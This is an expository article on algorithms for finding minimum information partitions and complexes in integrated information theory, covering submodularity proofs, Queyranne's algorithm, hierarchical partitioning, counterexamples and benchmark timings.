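# Masafumi Oizumi's algorithms for finding minimum information partitions and complexes

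## Why integrated information is hard to compute

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Its proponents start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified, and infer what a physical system must be like to support an experience. They hold that consciousness depends on how far a system's causal workings exceed those of its separate parts. They call this excess integrated information and write its size as Φ (phi). Researchers can calculate Φ directly only for very small systems, because its definition requires comparing every way of dividing the system.

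Masafumi Oizumi was first author of the 2014 paper that set out IIT 3.0, the third version of the theory, and then turned to measuring integrated information in practice. From 2017 on, Oizumi worked with Jun Kitazono, Shohei Hidaka, Ryota Kanai and others on algorithms that find the relevant division of a system without trying every possible one. These algorithms compute simpler measures that researchers can estimate from recordings, not the Φ that IIT itself defines.

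### The weakest cut

Suppose a system has four elements, A, B, C and D. A and B strongly influence each other, as do C and D, but neither pair influences the other. Separating A and C from B and D breaks every link in the system and loses much information, while a cut between the two pairs loses none. Φ is measured at the cut that loses the least information, so it is zero here. An average over all cuts would be above zero, and the two unrelated pairs would count as one integrated system.

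Φ is the information a system loses when it is divided at its minimum information partition (MIP), the partition across which it loses the least information. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, explain this choice using the general case of two independent subsystems. Separating them loses no information, so Φ is zero, as it should be. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, compare the idea to a chain, which is as strong as its weakest link. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, calls the MIP the "cruelest cut". Most practical work considers only bipartitions, which divide the elements into two non-empty groups. Finding the MIP then means finding the group S that gives the smallest loss, Φ(S), when it is separated from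 the rest.

The MIP is defined for a system with fixed borders, but IIT also needs a way to determine those borders. A complex is a subsystem whose loss at its own MIP is above zero and greater than that of every larger subsystem containing it. In the example, A and B together form a complex, since adding C or D produces a system that can be cut with no loss. A main complex is a complex whose loss is also at least as great as that of every smaller subsystem inside it.

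### Four sources of cost

IIT's calculations start from a transition probability matrix, a table of how likely each state of a system is to follow each other state. A system of N on/off elements has 2^N states, and to fill in the table, an experimenter would have to put the system into every one of them and observe what happens next. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* that this is practically impossible for a real neural system. Passive recording does not solve the problem, because some states may never occur during the recording.

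The number of possible partitions also grows quickly with the number of elements, N. Each element can go on either side of a cut, which gives 2^N assignments. Swapping the sides gives the same cut, so only half of these are distinct, and one of those leaves a side empty. That leaves 2^(N−1) − 1 bipartitions, or 524,287 for 20 elements. The number grows much faster if a partition can have more than two parts. For example, 12 elements have 2,047 bipartitions but, by Toker and Sommer's count, 4,213,597 partitions of all sizes.

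The search for complexes multiplies this work, because a system of N elements has 2^N − N − 1 subsystems with more than one element, and each has its own MIP. Together, these subsystems have (3^N + 1)/2 − 2^N bipartitions.

| Elements (N) | States | Bipartitions of the whole | Subsystems | Bipartitions of all subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 15 | 26 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 511 | 1,013 | 28,501 |
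| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | 1,048,555 | about 1.7 billion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 540 million | about 1.1 billion | about 100 trillion |

IIT 3.0 and 4.0 require further computation to analyze the groups of elements within a subsystem. Any such group may be a "mechanism", meaning that its present state constrains the past and future states of some group of elements, known as its purview. A subsystem of n elements has 2^n − 1 possible mechanisms. Each must be tested against the possible purviews, and each pairing of mechanism and purview requires a separate partition search. IIT 3.0 requires this analysis for every candidate subsystem and again after every cut of that subsystem, while IIT 4.0 postpones it until the complexes are known.

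All of these counts describe exhaustive search. They don't prove the problem is hard, because some other method may find the right answer without checking most of the candidates. Hidaka and Oizumi found such a method for the MIP under the simplest practical measure.

### Φ in IIT 4.0

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, introduced the theory's fourth version, and the journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* followed in 2023. The calculation begins with a subsystem in its current state s. From the transition probabilities it picks out an effect state s′, roughly the next state that s makes most likely in comparison with chance, and a cause state in a similar way. A partition then replaces the severed connections with random noise. On the effect side, the loss across a partition θ is

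φe(θ) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / pθ(s′ | s)],

where p is the probability in the intact system and pθ the probability after the cut. Negative values count as zero. If the intact system moves to s′ with probability 0.8 and the cut one with probability 0.4, the loss is 0.8. The cause side has a corresponding loss, and the smaller of the two is the subsystem's loss for that partition.

These partitions can have any number of parts, and each part may lose its inputs, its outputs or both, so there are more of them than the undirected ones counted above. A cut around a single element tends to produce a small loss simply because it severs few connections. IIT 4.0 therefore divides each loss by the largest number of connections the partition could affect. That number is five when the cut removes links from one unit to five others, and nine when it removes links from three units to three others.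 The MIP is the partition with the smallest loss after this division, but the subsystem's integrated information, φs, is the undivided loss at that partition. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* had already normalised the loss in 2008, using a different divisor. Researchers still disagree over whether the practical measures should be normalised too.

IIT 4.0 finds complexes by selecting the subsystem with the highest φs, setting its units aside and repeating the search on the remaining units. This compares a subsystem with every other subsystem that shares units with it, whereas the definition given earlier compares it only with those that contain it. One six-unit network in the 2023 article has a φs of 0.15 as a whole, but four of its units have a φs of 0.27 on their own, so the complex is those four units rather than the whole network.

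Once the complexes are identified, the calculation lists each one's "distinctions" (mechanisms with an irreducible cause and effect) and "relations" (overlaps among those causes and effects). Φ is the sum of their φ values. In IIT 4.0, Φ is therefore no longer the loss at a single system-wide cut. φs is the quantity that resembles what Oizumi's algorithms minimise, and it can differ greatly from Φ. Six units in a one-way ring have a φs of 1.74 and a Φ of only 7.65. A more varied lattice of six units, with 27 distinctions and over 1.5 million relations, reaches a Φ of 11,452. A formula gives the total for the relations without listing them, but each distinction must still be evaluated individually.

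PyPhi, the standard software for these calculations, has a running time that grows in proportion to n × 53^n for n elements, which limits it in practice to about 10 to 12 elements (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, *PyPhi*, 2018). On 32 processor cores, a ring of three logic gates took about a second, five gates 16 seconds, and seven gates 2.75 hours. Testing only the cuts that separate a single element from the rest reduced the seven-gate time to 0.63 hours, but this method gives only an upper bound on Φ. Studies that need many exact values use networks well below the size limit. For example, *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019) covers 2,032 random networks of at most six elements.

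The position in 2026 is much the same. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, revised φs once more, so that a fully deterministic system now scores zero, and illustrated the change on simple systems with PyPhi. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, write that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that the figures obtained so far are proxies for IIT's quantities, not approximations to them. Later in the year, a sleep study, *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, did report Φ values from IIT 4.0, calculated with PyPhi from a matrix of transition probabilities. These are Φ values for the matrix and may not be the circuit's, because Φ depends on how one divides the circuit into components, how long a time step one takes and what counts as a state. IIT requires the choices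 that make integrated information greatest.

### Three measures for recorded data

Oizumi's algorithms work with quantities that need only a time series. Let X be the state of the whole system at one moment and X′ its state a step later. Two parts of the system have states M1 and M2 at the earlier moment, M1′ and M2′ at the later one. The recording gives an estimate of the actual joint distribution, p(X, X′). Kitazono and colleagues compare it with a distribution q in which certain links between the parts are missing, and choose q to be as close to p as that restriction allows. The distance that remains is the integrated information:

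Φ = min over q of Σ p(x, x′) log [p(x, x′) / q(x, x′)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost by using q in place of p. Three choices of which links to leave out give three measures. In the formulas, H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, and a vertical bar means "given".

- Mutual information, ΦMI, removes every link between the parts, so that q(X, X′) = q(M1, M1′) q(M2, M2′). The distance works out as ΦMI = H(M1, M1′) + H(M2, M2′) − H(X, X′).
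- Stochastic interaction, ΦSI, removes the influences that run from one part's past to the other's present, and also the dependence between the parts at the present moment: q(X′ | X) = q(M1′ | M1) q(M2′ | M2). Here ΦSI = H(M1′ | M1) + H(M2′ | M2) − H(X′ | X).
- Geometric integrated information, ΦG, removes only the influences from past to present. Each part's present may depend on its own past alone, so q(M1′ | X) = q(M1′ | M1), and likewise for M2. In general there is no explicit formula for the minimum.

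The three measures always satisfy ΦG ≤ ΦSI ≤ ΦMI. Any distribution q that lacks all links also meets the restriction for ΦSI, and any q that meets the restriction for ΦSI also meets the one for ΦG. A looser restriction leaves more distributions to choose from, so the closest one cannot be further away.

The choice of measure matters even for a system of two elements. Suppose the elements are not connected to each other, but both copy the same outside coin toss, with a fresh toss at each step. ΦG is zero because the past has no bearing on the present. ΦSI is one bit because the elements agree now, and ΦMI is two bits because it also includes their agreement at the earlier moment. In 2016, Oizumi and colleagues objected to stochastic interaction because, they argued, integrated information should never exceed the information that the whole system's past carries about its present. That limit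 is zero in this case, and ΦG respects it.

### Observation and perturbation

No mechanisms enter into these measures, so that part of the cost disappears. The price is a double gap between them and IIT's Φ.

One difference between IIT and the practical measures is the source of their probabilities. IIT uses the probabilities obtained by forcing the system into all its possible states, with equal weight on each. The practical measures use the states that occurred. Suppose B copies A, but A stays off throughout the recording. Neither element varies, so all three measures are zero, although switching A on would have revealed its influence on B. IIT's method is unavailable for continuous signals such as voltages because, as Oizumi and colleagues note, no unique distribution corresponds to "all states equally likely". The practical measures also average over the states in the data, while IIT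 4.0 assigns a value to the system's current state.

The other gap is that ΦMI counts dependence that is not causal, as the coin tosses show. ΦG is closer to IIT's concept of integrated information, and Kitazono and colleagues describe it as measuring only causal influences. But with observed data, that description holds only if nothing outside the recording drives the system. A hidden source that reaches one electrode a time step before another produces the same pattern in the data as an influence between the two recorded sites.

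### The Gaussian assumption

Even with observed probabilities, the sum in the definition runs over every combination of past and present states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with N. Researchers avoid this sum by assuming that the data follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Covariances, which measure how pairs of variables vary together, then fully determine the dependence between the elements. Recordings from 100 electrodes at two moments require estimating 20,100 covariances, whereas 100 on/off elements would have about 10^30 states.

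The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so mutual information reduces to

ΦMI = ½ log (|Σ1| |Σ2| / |Σ|),

where Σ1 and Σ2 are the covariance matrices of the two parts, past and present together, and Σ is that of the whole. A computer evaluates such determinants in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of N. ΦSI has a similar expression. For ΦG, Toker and Sommer fit a linear model that predicts the present from the past, X′ = AX + E, where A holds the strengths of the influences and E is the prediction error. They then fit it again with all influences between the parts set to zero. ΦG is half the logarithm of the ratio between the determinants of the two error covariances, the restricted model's over the full one's. The restricted fit has no known closed formula, so they find it by successive approximation.

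Calculations that assume Gaussian data can miss dependence between elements. Suppose one element switches on exactly when two others disagree, and those two behave like independent fair coins. Every covariance among the three is then zero, so a Gaussian calculation shows no dependence, even though the pair completely determines the third element. Toker and Sommer checked that their own data were approximately Gaussian before relying on this assumption.

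The assumption makes the loss across a single cut quick to compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of cuts. An exhaustive search for 100 electrodes would have to evaluate about 6 × 10^29 of them.

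## What is proved about the search algorithms

An exhaustive search is unnecessary if the measure of loss has a property called submodularity. In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017), Hidaka and Oizumi showed that mutual information, ΦMI, has this property, so an algorithm that Maurice Queyranne published in 1998 finds the MIP exactly. For 100 elements, the algorithm needs only about 167,000 evaluations.

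### Submodularity

Let f be a function that assigns a number to every set of elements. It is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T and any element u outside T,

f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T).

A function f of sets is submodular if adding a new element to a set raises f at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. Equivalently, f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for any two sets S and T, where S ∪ T is their union and S ∩ T their overlap. Hidaka and Oizumi compare submodularity to convexity, the bowl shape that lets a computer find the lowest point of a continuous function without checking everywhere.

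Entropy is submodular. Adding an element u to a set S raises the entropy by H(u | S), the uncertainty about u that remains when S is known. Knowing more elements cannot increase that uncertainty, so adding u to a larger set T that contains S raises the entropy by the same amount or less.

The loss across a cut between S and the rest of the system V is

ΦMI(S) = H(S) + H(V∖S) − H(V),

where V∖S contains the elements outside S, and each element stands for its past and present states together. The first term is submodular because entropy is. Moving u into S also lowers the second term, by the uncertainty about u given the elements that stay outside. The larger S is, the fewer elements stay outside and the bigger this drop, so the second term is submodular too. The third term is constant, which makes the whole expression submodular. It is also symmetric, meaning that S and V∖S have the same value,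 since both describe the same cut.

This argument holds even when the data are not Gaussian, because any valid covariance matrix belongs to some Gaussian distribution, and the losses calculated from it are submodular. But the search then finds the MIP of the fitted Gaussian, which may differ from the MIP of the recorded system.

### Queyranne's algorithm

For mutual information, the algorithm has four steps:

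1. Put the elements in order. Start with any element, then keep adding the one that has the most mutual information with the group chosen so far.
2. Take the last two elements in the order, t and then u. Record the loss from cutting u off from everything else.
3. Merge t and u into a single element that later cuts cannot divide.
4. Repeat from step 1 until everything has merged into one element. The cut with the smallest recorded loss is the MIP.

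The method works because no cut that separates t from u, the final pair, loses less than cutting off u alone. If the MIP of the system separates t from u, the cut recorded in step 2 is therefore just as good. If the MIP keeps them together, it is still available after the merger.

To prove the property, Queyranne used a more general rule for step 1. Let g be a submodular function for which the loss equals g(S) + g(V∖S), apart from a constant. If W is the group chosen so far, the next element is the u with the smallest g(W ∪ {u}) − g({u}). With entropy as g, this is the element with the most mutual information with W. At every stage of the ordering,

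g(W) + g({y}) ≤ g(W∖X) + g(X ∪ {y}),

where y is any element not yet chosen and X is any part of W that leaves out the element added last. The proof is by induction and needs only submodularity and the rule for choosing the next element. At the final stage, W contains everything except u, and the last element added to it is t. Setting y = u makes the left side the loss from cutting off u alone. The right side is the loss from a cut that puts X and u on one side and t on the other. Varying X produces every cut that separates t from u.

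Ordering n elements takes n − 1 evaluations to choose the second element, n − 2 to choose the third, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. Each merger leaves one fewer element, so all the rounds together take (N³ − N)/6 evaluations. Computer scientists write this as O(N³), meaning that the number of evaluations grows no faster than in proportion to N³. With Gaussian data, each evaluation requires computing a determinant, so the running time can grow faster than N³.

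*Q-Clustering* (2006), by Narasimhan, Jojic and Bilmes, applied Queyranne's algorithm to mutual information before Hidaka and Oizumi did. Hidaka and Oizumi found this study while their own paper was under review, and they acknowledge in the 2018 journal version that its two-part method is essentially the same as theirs. They describe their own contributions as the explicit connection to the MIP of IIT and an exact search for more than two parts, for which *Q-Clustering* had only an approximate method.

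### An example with four variables

Suppose a system consists of four Gaussian variables. Variables 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, variables 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.6, and there is no correlation between the pairs. Two Gaussian variables with correlation r share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of mutual information, which is 0.737 bits for the first pair and 0.322 for the second. The system has seven bipartitions:

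| Cut | Pairs it separates | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} from {3,4} | neither | 0 |
| 3 or 4 from the rest | 3 and 4 | 0.322 |
| 1 or 2 from the rest | 1 and 2 | 0.737 |
| {1,3} from {2,4}, or {1,4} from {2,3} | both | 1.059 |

If Queyranne's algorithm starts from variable 1, it adds 2 next, because 3 and 4 share no information with 1. Variables 3 and 4 then tie, so either can come last. If 4 does, the algorithm records a loss of 0.322 for cutting it off and merges 4 with 3. In the second round the order is 1, 2, {3,4}. The algorithm records a loss of zero for cutting off {3,4} and merges {3,4} with 2. The only cut left separates 1 from the rest and loses 0.737. The smallest of the three recorded losses is zero, so the MIP is the cut between {1,2} and {3,4}.

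The whole system has zero loss, so it is not a complex. {1,2} is a complex because it loses 0.737 bits at its only cut and every larger subsystem containing it can be cut without loss. {3,4} is a complex for the same reason, with a loss of 0.322 bits. Both are also main complexes because the only smaller subsystems they contain are single elements, which have no loss. {3,4} qualifies even though its loss is lower than that of {1,2}, because the definition does not require comparing the two.

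### More than two parts

When a partition has k parts, the loss is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. Hidaka and Oizumi search for the best three-part partition by nesting one two-part search inside another. The outer search divides the system into U and the rest. For each U, an inner search finds the second cut, on either side of the first, that gives the smallest loss. The outer search makes roughly N³ evaluations, each requiring about N³ inner ones, so the total is O(N⁶) for three parts and O(N^(3(k−1))) for k parts. For 100 elements and three parts, this is on the order of 10^12 evaluations, compared with about 9 × 10^46 possible partitions.

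The guarantee requires the combined loss from the two cuts to be a submodular function of U. Hidaka (2018), in *Polynomial algorithm for k-partition minimization of monotone submodular function*, offers a proof of this for any submodular f that never decreases as a set grows, as is true of the entropy of discrete variables. However, there is a counterexample with six elements. Suppose A and B share the results of ten coin tosses, as do E and F, while C and E share one toss and D and F share another. The combined losses are then as follows:

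- If U is {A,B,C}, the first cut loses the toss that C and E share, and separating C from A and B loses nothing more. The total is 1 bit.
- If U is {A,B,D}, the total is also 1 bit.
- If U is their union, {A,B,C,D}, the first cut loses two tosses and the second loses nothing. The total is 2 bits.
- If U is their overlap, {A,B}, the first cut loses nothing, but the cheapest second cut loses one toss. The total is 1 bit.

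Submodularity would require 1 + 1 to be at least 2 + 1. The counterexample means that Hidaka's proof does not establish that the nested search is exact for three or more parts, though it doesn't show that the search returns a wrong partition. For exactly three parts, Hidaka also cites a separate polynomial-time algorithm that Okumoto and colleagues published in 2012. The counterexample does not affect the two-part result, and Kitazono and colleagues considered only bipartitions in their 2018 study of the other measures.

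### From the weakest cut to complexes

Queyranne's algorithm finds the MIP of one system. Running it on every subsystem to find the complexes would still take exponential time. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2020) introduced an algorithm that avoids this, hierarchical partitioning for complex search (HPC), in *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems*.

HPC requires the loss to be monotonic, meaning that adding elements to either side of a cut never lowers the loss across it. Mutual information has this property. If I(S; T) is the mutual information between the two sides, then adding a group U to S gives

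I(S ∪ U; T) = I(S; T) + I(U; T | S),

and the last term, the information that U adds about T when S is already known, is never negative.

Suppose the MIP of the whole system V divides it into a left and a right side, and a smaller subsystem S has elements on both sides. The same cut also divides S. By monotonicity, removing elements cannot increase the loss across a cut, so this cut loses no more in S than in V. The MIP of S cannot lose more than this cut does, so the loss of S at its MIP is no greater than that of V. A complex must have a greater loss than every larger subsystem containing it, so S cannot be a complex.

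This rules out every subsystem that straddles the MIP. Any complex is either the whole system or entirely on one side of the MIP, and the same argument applies within each side. HPC therefore cuts the system at its MIP, cuts each part at its own MIP, and continues until only single elements remain. Breaking N elements apart takes N − 1 cuts, so the procedure examines only N − 1 subsystems. For seven elements, that is 6 subsystems instead of 120. *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome* (Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi, 2022) prints 57 instead of 120 in its seven-node illustration, but its formula, 2^N − N − 1, gives 57 for six nodes.

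In the four-variable example, HPC examines {1,2}, {3,4} and the whole system. It skips the other eight subsystems, such as {1,3} and {1,2,3}, because they contain variables from both sides of the MIP.

A second step selects the complexes from the N − 1 candidate subsystems. A candidate is a complex if its loss is above zero and greater than that of every candidate containing it. Larger subsystems that are not candidates can be ignored, because the MIP of a candidate containing it splits each one, so its loss is no greater than that candidate's. For the same reason, a complex is a main complex if no candidate inside it has a greater loss. If a system has several MIPs, HPC may produce different candidates depending on which one it uses, but it always finds the same complexes.

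When the loss is mutual information, HPC runs Queyranne's algorithm N − 1 times, mostly on systems smaller than the whole. If every MIP divides its system in half, the total number of evaluations is about a third more than for a single search of the whole. In the worst case, every MIP splits off one element, and the total grows as N⁴.

The procedure also shows that for any two complexes, either one contains the other or they share no elements. This would not be true if the definition compared a subsystem only with the smaller ones inside it. In a network where every node connects equally strongly to every other, each added node makes the network harder to cut, so every subnetwork would then qualify as a complex. Under the actual definition, only the whole network does.

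### Networks with directed connections

HPC can also find complexes in a wiring diagram, without recordings of activity. Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) applied it to networks whose connections have a direction and a weight. They measured the strength of the connection across a cut by adding up the weights in each direction and taking the smaller sum. If the weights total 3 from left to right and 1 from right to left, the strength is 1. Averaging the two sums would give 2, the same as for a cut with a total weight of 2 in each direction. If all the connections run one way, the strength is zero. The idea of taking the smaller value comes from IIT 3.0, which does the same with its cause and effect values.

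This measure is monotonic, because adding a node to one side can add connections across the cut but cannot remove any. HPC therefore still finds all the complexes. But the measure is not submodular, so Queyranne's algorithm might miss the weakest cut. Suppose A connects to B and C, both of which connect to D, and every connection has a weight of 1. No connection enters {A,B} from outside, and none leaves {B,D}, so both sets have a strength of zero. Their overlap, {B}, and their union, {A,B,D}, each have a strength of 1, which violates the inequality.

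Kitazono and colleagues use a different method to find the weakest bipartition. The outgoing weight of a set of nodes is the total weight of the connections from that set to the rest of the network. A bipartition's strength is the smaller of its two sides' outgoing weights, so finding the weakest bipartition is the same as finding the set with the smallest outgoing weight. This is the minimum cut problem for directed networks, which they solve with an exact algorithm that Hao and Orlin published in 1994. For N nodes and E connections, the algorithm's running time grows at most in proportion to N × E × log(N²/E).

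One example network has ten nodes, A to J. The nodes E, F, I and J form the main complex, with a minimum cut of weight 2. Adding B gives a larger complex with a minimum cut of weight 1. The other five nodes connect to these only in one direction, so the whole network has a minimum cut of zero and is not a complex. Ignoring the directions of the connections brings four of those other five nodes into the main complex.

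Kitazono and colleagues also give each node a "coreness", the largest minimum-cut weight of any complex that contains it. They prove that no subnetwork containing the node has a larger minimum cut, so looking only at complexes does not understate the node's coreness. Unlike mutual information, the graph version misses interactions that arise only among three or more nodes, because a graph records only connections between pairs.

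### Measures without a guarantee

The proofs for recorded data cover mutual information but not the measures closer to IIT. As Kitazono and colleagues noted in 2018, stochastic interaction (ΦSI) and geometric integrated information (ΦG) are not submodular. Queyranne's algorithm still returns a partition for these measures, but that partition may not be the MIP, and only numerical tests can show how often it isn't.

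HPC can also fail with these measures, even if every MIP it uses is correct. Suppose A and C are on/off elements that swap states at every step, with all four combinations of their states equally likely, and B and D are exact copies of A and C. ΦSI is zero for the cut between {A,C} and {B,D}, because each pair fully determines its own next state. HPC could therefore make this cut and never evaluate A and D together. But D's state determines A's next state and A's determines D's, while neither element's state gives any information about its own next state. The subsystem {A,D} has a ΦSI of 2 bits, and every larger subsystem containing it has at most 1 bit, so A and D form a complex that HPC would miss if it made this cut. ΦG is not monotonic either, because it is zero for the cut between the pairs but above zero for {A,D}. Kitazono and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that IIT's own Φ also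 lacks the property HPC requires.

Normalisation removes the guarantee even for mutual information, because normalised mutual information is not submodular. Hidaka and Oizumi left normalisation out for this reason. Searches with and without it can select different cuts. Suppose splitting off one element, which has 1 bit of entropy, loses 1 bit, while a cut through the middle loses 2 bits and the half with less entropy has 10 bits. Without normalisation, the MIP is the cut that splits off the single element, because it loses less. Normalisation divides each loss by the entropy of the part with less entropy, which gives 1 for the single element and 0.2 for the middle cut, so the middle cut becomes the MIP.

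## How the algorithms perform in numerical tests

### Running time

For a system of 40 elements, Queyranne's algorithm finds the minimum information partition (MIP) in about a second, while an exhaustive search would take about 123 days. These figures come from Hidaka and Oizumi, who timed both searches on artificial Gaussian data with mutual information as the loss. They could run the exhaustive search only up to 16 elements, so the 123 days is an extrapolation. For 1,000 elements, they give a time of 9,738 seconds (2.7 hours) for Queyranne's algorithm.

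Kitazono and colleagues timed the search with the other two measures on simulated systems of 3 to 60 elements. The running time grew in proportion to N^3.066 for stochastic interaction (ΦSI) and N^4.776 for geometric integrated information (ΦG). The exponent for ΦSI is close to 3, the rate at which the number of evaluations grows, which suggests that the cost of each evaluation hardly rose over this range. ΦG takes longer because every cut requires successive approximation. Their fitted curves give these times:

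| Elements | ΦSI, Queyranne | ΦSI, exhaustive | ΦG, Queyranne | ΦG, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 seconds | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 50 | 24 seconds | 2,000 years | 2 hours | 460,000 years |
| 100 | 197 seconds | 4 × 10^17 years | 2.3 days | 2 × 10^21 years |

An exhaustive search with ΦSI would take an estimated 1.16 × 10^25 seconds for 100 elements. All times for 100 elements are extrapolated from curves fitted to the measured times, which already strayed slightly from the curves in the largest systems tested.

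HPC, the search for complexes, can handle several hundred elements in a practical time when the loss is mutual information, and several thousand nodes on wiring diagrams. Kitazono and colleagues timed the wiring-diagram version on random networks in 2022 and found that the running time grew in proportion to N^3.419, where N is the number of nodes. Their curve gives about 10 minutes for 1,000 nodes and 7 hours for 3,000. An exhaustive search took about 3.5 times as long with each added node. At that rate, it would take five days for 20 nodes and almost 4,000 years for 30.

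### Accuracy where no proof applies

Hidaka and Oizumi confirmed that, with mutual information, Queyranne's algorithm agreed with exhaustive search for up to 16 elements. The proof already guarantees this agreement for Gaussian data, so it is more informative to test whether the algorithm finds the right cut in non-Gaussian data. They simulated a chain of 30 chaotic units, each influenced by its neighbours, and varied the strength of the link between units 20 and 21. When that link was absent or weak, the algorithm tended to cut the chain there, and it did so less often as the link grew stronger.

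Most units' values did not follow a Gaussian distribution, so Hidaka and Oizumi also estimated the mutual information between each pair of units directly from how often each combination of values occurred. The correlation between these estimates and the Gaussian ones was 0.96 across the 435 pairs. This check covered only pairs, so it could not detect dependence that arises only among three or more units.

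Kitazono and colleagues tested the algorithm on ΦSI and ΦG, which are not submodular, by comparing it with exhaustive search on simulated systems of 14 elements. Such a system has 8,191 bipartitions, few enough to check them all. Each element's next value was a weighted sum of the elements' present values plus random noise. In the unstructured systems, every element could influence every other. In the two-block systems, the two halves did not influence each other, but the noise in one half was correlated with the noise in the other.

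Kitazono and colleagues generated 100 systems of each type at each of two noise levels. With ΦSI, the algorithm found the MIP every time. With ΦG, it found the MIP in all the unstructured systems and in 97% of the two-block systems at both noise levels. Changing the noise level rescales every variable by the same factor and leaves both measures unchanged, so the two levels repeat the same test. The combined result for ΦG in two-block systems is therefore 194 out of 200.

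In the six misses, the algorithm chose the second- or third-best cut. The loss across that cut was on average between 3% and 8% of the mean loss over all cuts, so Kitazono and colleagues conclude that such errors would hardly affect the measured amount of integrated information. But the partition itself was badly wrong, since the algorithm split off a single element from the other 13, while the true MIP separated the two halves. The error also matters for finding complexes, because ΦG across the true MIP is exactly zero, so the system cannot be a complex, but the algorithm returned a small positive number.

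The perfect score for ΦSI may partly reflect how the systems were built. The influences between elements were so weak that past values accounted for only about 1% of each element's variance, and most of the dependence came from correlated noise. If the influences over time disappeared, ΦSI would equal the mutual information between the parts' present states, which is submodular. ΦG ignores dependence at the present moment, so this does not explain its high score.

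Kitazono and colleagues repeated the test on recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain of a macaque, Chibi, who was awake with its eyes covered. From one minute of data, they drew 100 random sets of 14 signals and compared the algorithm with exhaustive search on each. The algorithm found the MIP in every set for both measures.

### Comparison with a random search

For larger systems, Kitazono and colleagues compared Queyranne's algorithm with replica exchange Monte Carlo, a random search that favours cuts with low losses. It visits the cut around a group S with a probability proportional to exp(−βΦ(S)). The smaller β is, the more freely the search moves away from the lowest losses it has found. A search with a single β can get stuck at a cut that is better than similar cuts but not the best overall, so the method runs several searches with different values of β and regularly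 swaps cuts between them.

They tested 80 simulated systems of 50 elements with ΦSI and 80 of 20 elements with ΦG. (These are the sizes in the paper's results, but its introduction and discussion swap them.) They also used ΦSI on 15 one-minute recordings of 64 signals from Chibi. ΦG was too slow for these recordings. The two methods chose the same cut every time, but they needed very different numbers of evaluations:

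| Test | Queyranne's algorithm | Random search, until it converged | Random search, until it first reached its final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΦSI, 50 simulated elements | 41,699 | 274,000 to 340,000 | 4,500 to 9,100 |
| ΦG, 20 simulated elements | 2,679 | 122,000 to 146,000 | 250 to 890 |
| ΦSI, 64 signals from Chibi | 87,423 | 608,000 | 15,900 |

The figures for the random search are averages, and the ranges cover different types of simulated system. The counts for Queyranne's algorithm are about twice the (N³ − N)/6 given earlier. They match a version that evaluates Φ twice for each candidate element, once with the group chosen so far and once alone. This version also evaluates Φ once for each cut it records.

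The random search usually reached its final cut before Queyranne's algorithm would have finished, but a user cannot tell that the cut is final until the search has run much longer. Kitazono and colleagues suggest that the random search could be the better choice for systems much larger than 100 elements if there were a reliable rule for stopping it early.

The two methods could agree and both miss the MIP, though Kitazono and colleagues argue that such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. In the two-block systems with ΦG, the MIP is known to be the cut between the halves, and both methods found it every time. For the unstructured systems of 20 elements, an exhaustive search would have given a firmer answer, and Kitazono and colleagues' timing curve suggests it would have taken only about 1.6 hours per system.

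Kitazono and colleagues warn that nobody can tell in advance whether the algorithm will work on a new dataset. They recommend first comparing it with exhaustive search on small, randomly chosen subsets of the data, and then with replica exchange Monte Carlo on larger subsets. If it does at least as well as the Monte Carlo method, they consider it reasonable to use it on the full dataset. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will work on the full dataset, because the whole system may have a weak cut that doesn't appear in small subsets.

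### The dispute over normalisation

Toker and Sommer obtained much worse results with Queyranne's algorithm. They simulated 100 networks of 14 or 16 coupled oscillators, and the algorithm found the best cut in only three. They also divided recordings from two macaques into 224 overlapping sets of 14 electrodes, and it found the best cut in 40. For one of the macaques, Chibi, it succeeded in 18 of 112 sets. Kitazono and colleagues had reported 100 successes out of 100 on recordings from the same animal.

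The results are compatible because the two groups minimised different functions. Kitazono and colleagues looked for the cut with the lowest ΦG, while Toker and Sommer used normalised ΦG, which is ΦG divided by the entropy of whichever part has less entropy. Toker and Sommer accept that Queyranne's algorithm is a fast and valid way to minimise unnormalised ΦG. Hidaka and Oizumi had left open whether the algorithm would still give a good approximation with normalised measures, and Toker and Sommer's tests suggest that for ΦG it usually does not.

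Toker and Sommer normalise because the cut with the lowest ΦG often separates one or two elements from everything else. They think such cuts have little functional relevance, since they do not expect the brain to be organised as one isolated site and the rest. There is also a statistical reason to correct for size. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018), a comparison of several measures, notes that two very unequal parts can share less information than two equal ones.

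Queyranne's algorithm still tended to choose unequal cuts when Toker and Sommer applied it to normalised ΦG. In the monkey recordings, it split off a single electrode in 145 of the 224 sets, while the best cut did so in 39. In the simulated networks, they compared its cuts with the best ones using the Rand index, which is the proportion of pairs of elements that are together in both partitions or separated in both. The average was about 0.58, whereas two unrelated cuts that each divide a system in half would score about 0.5.

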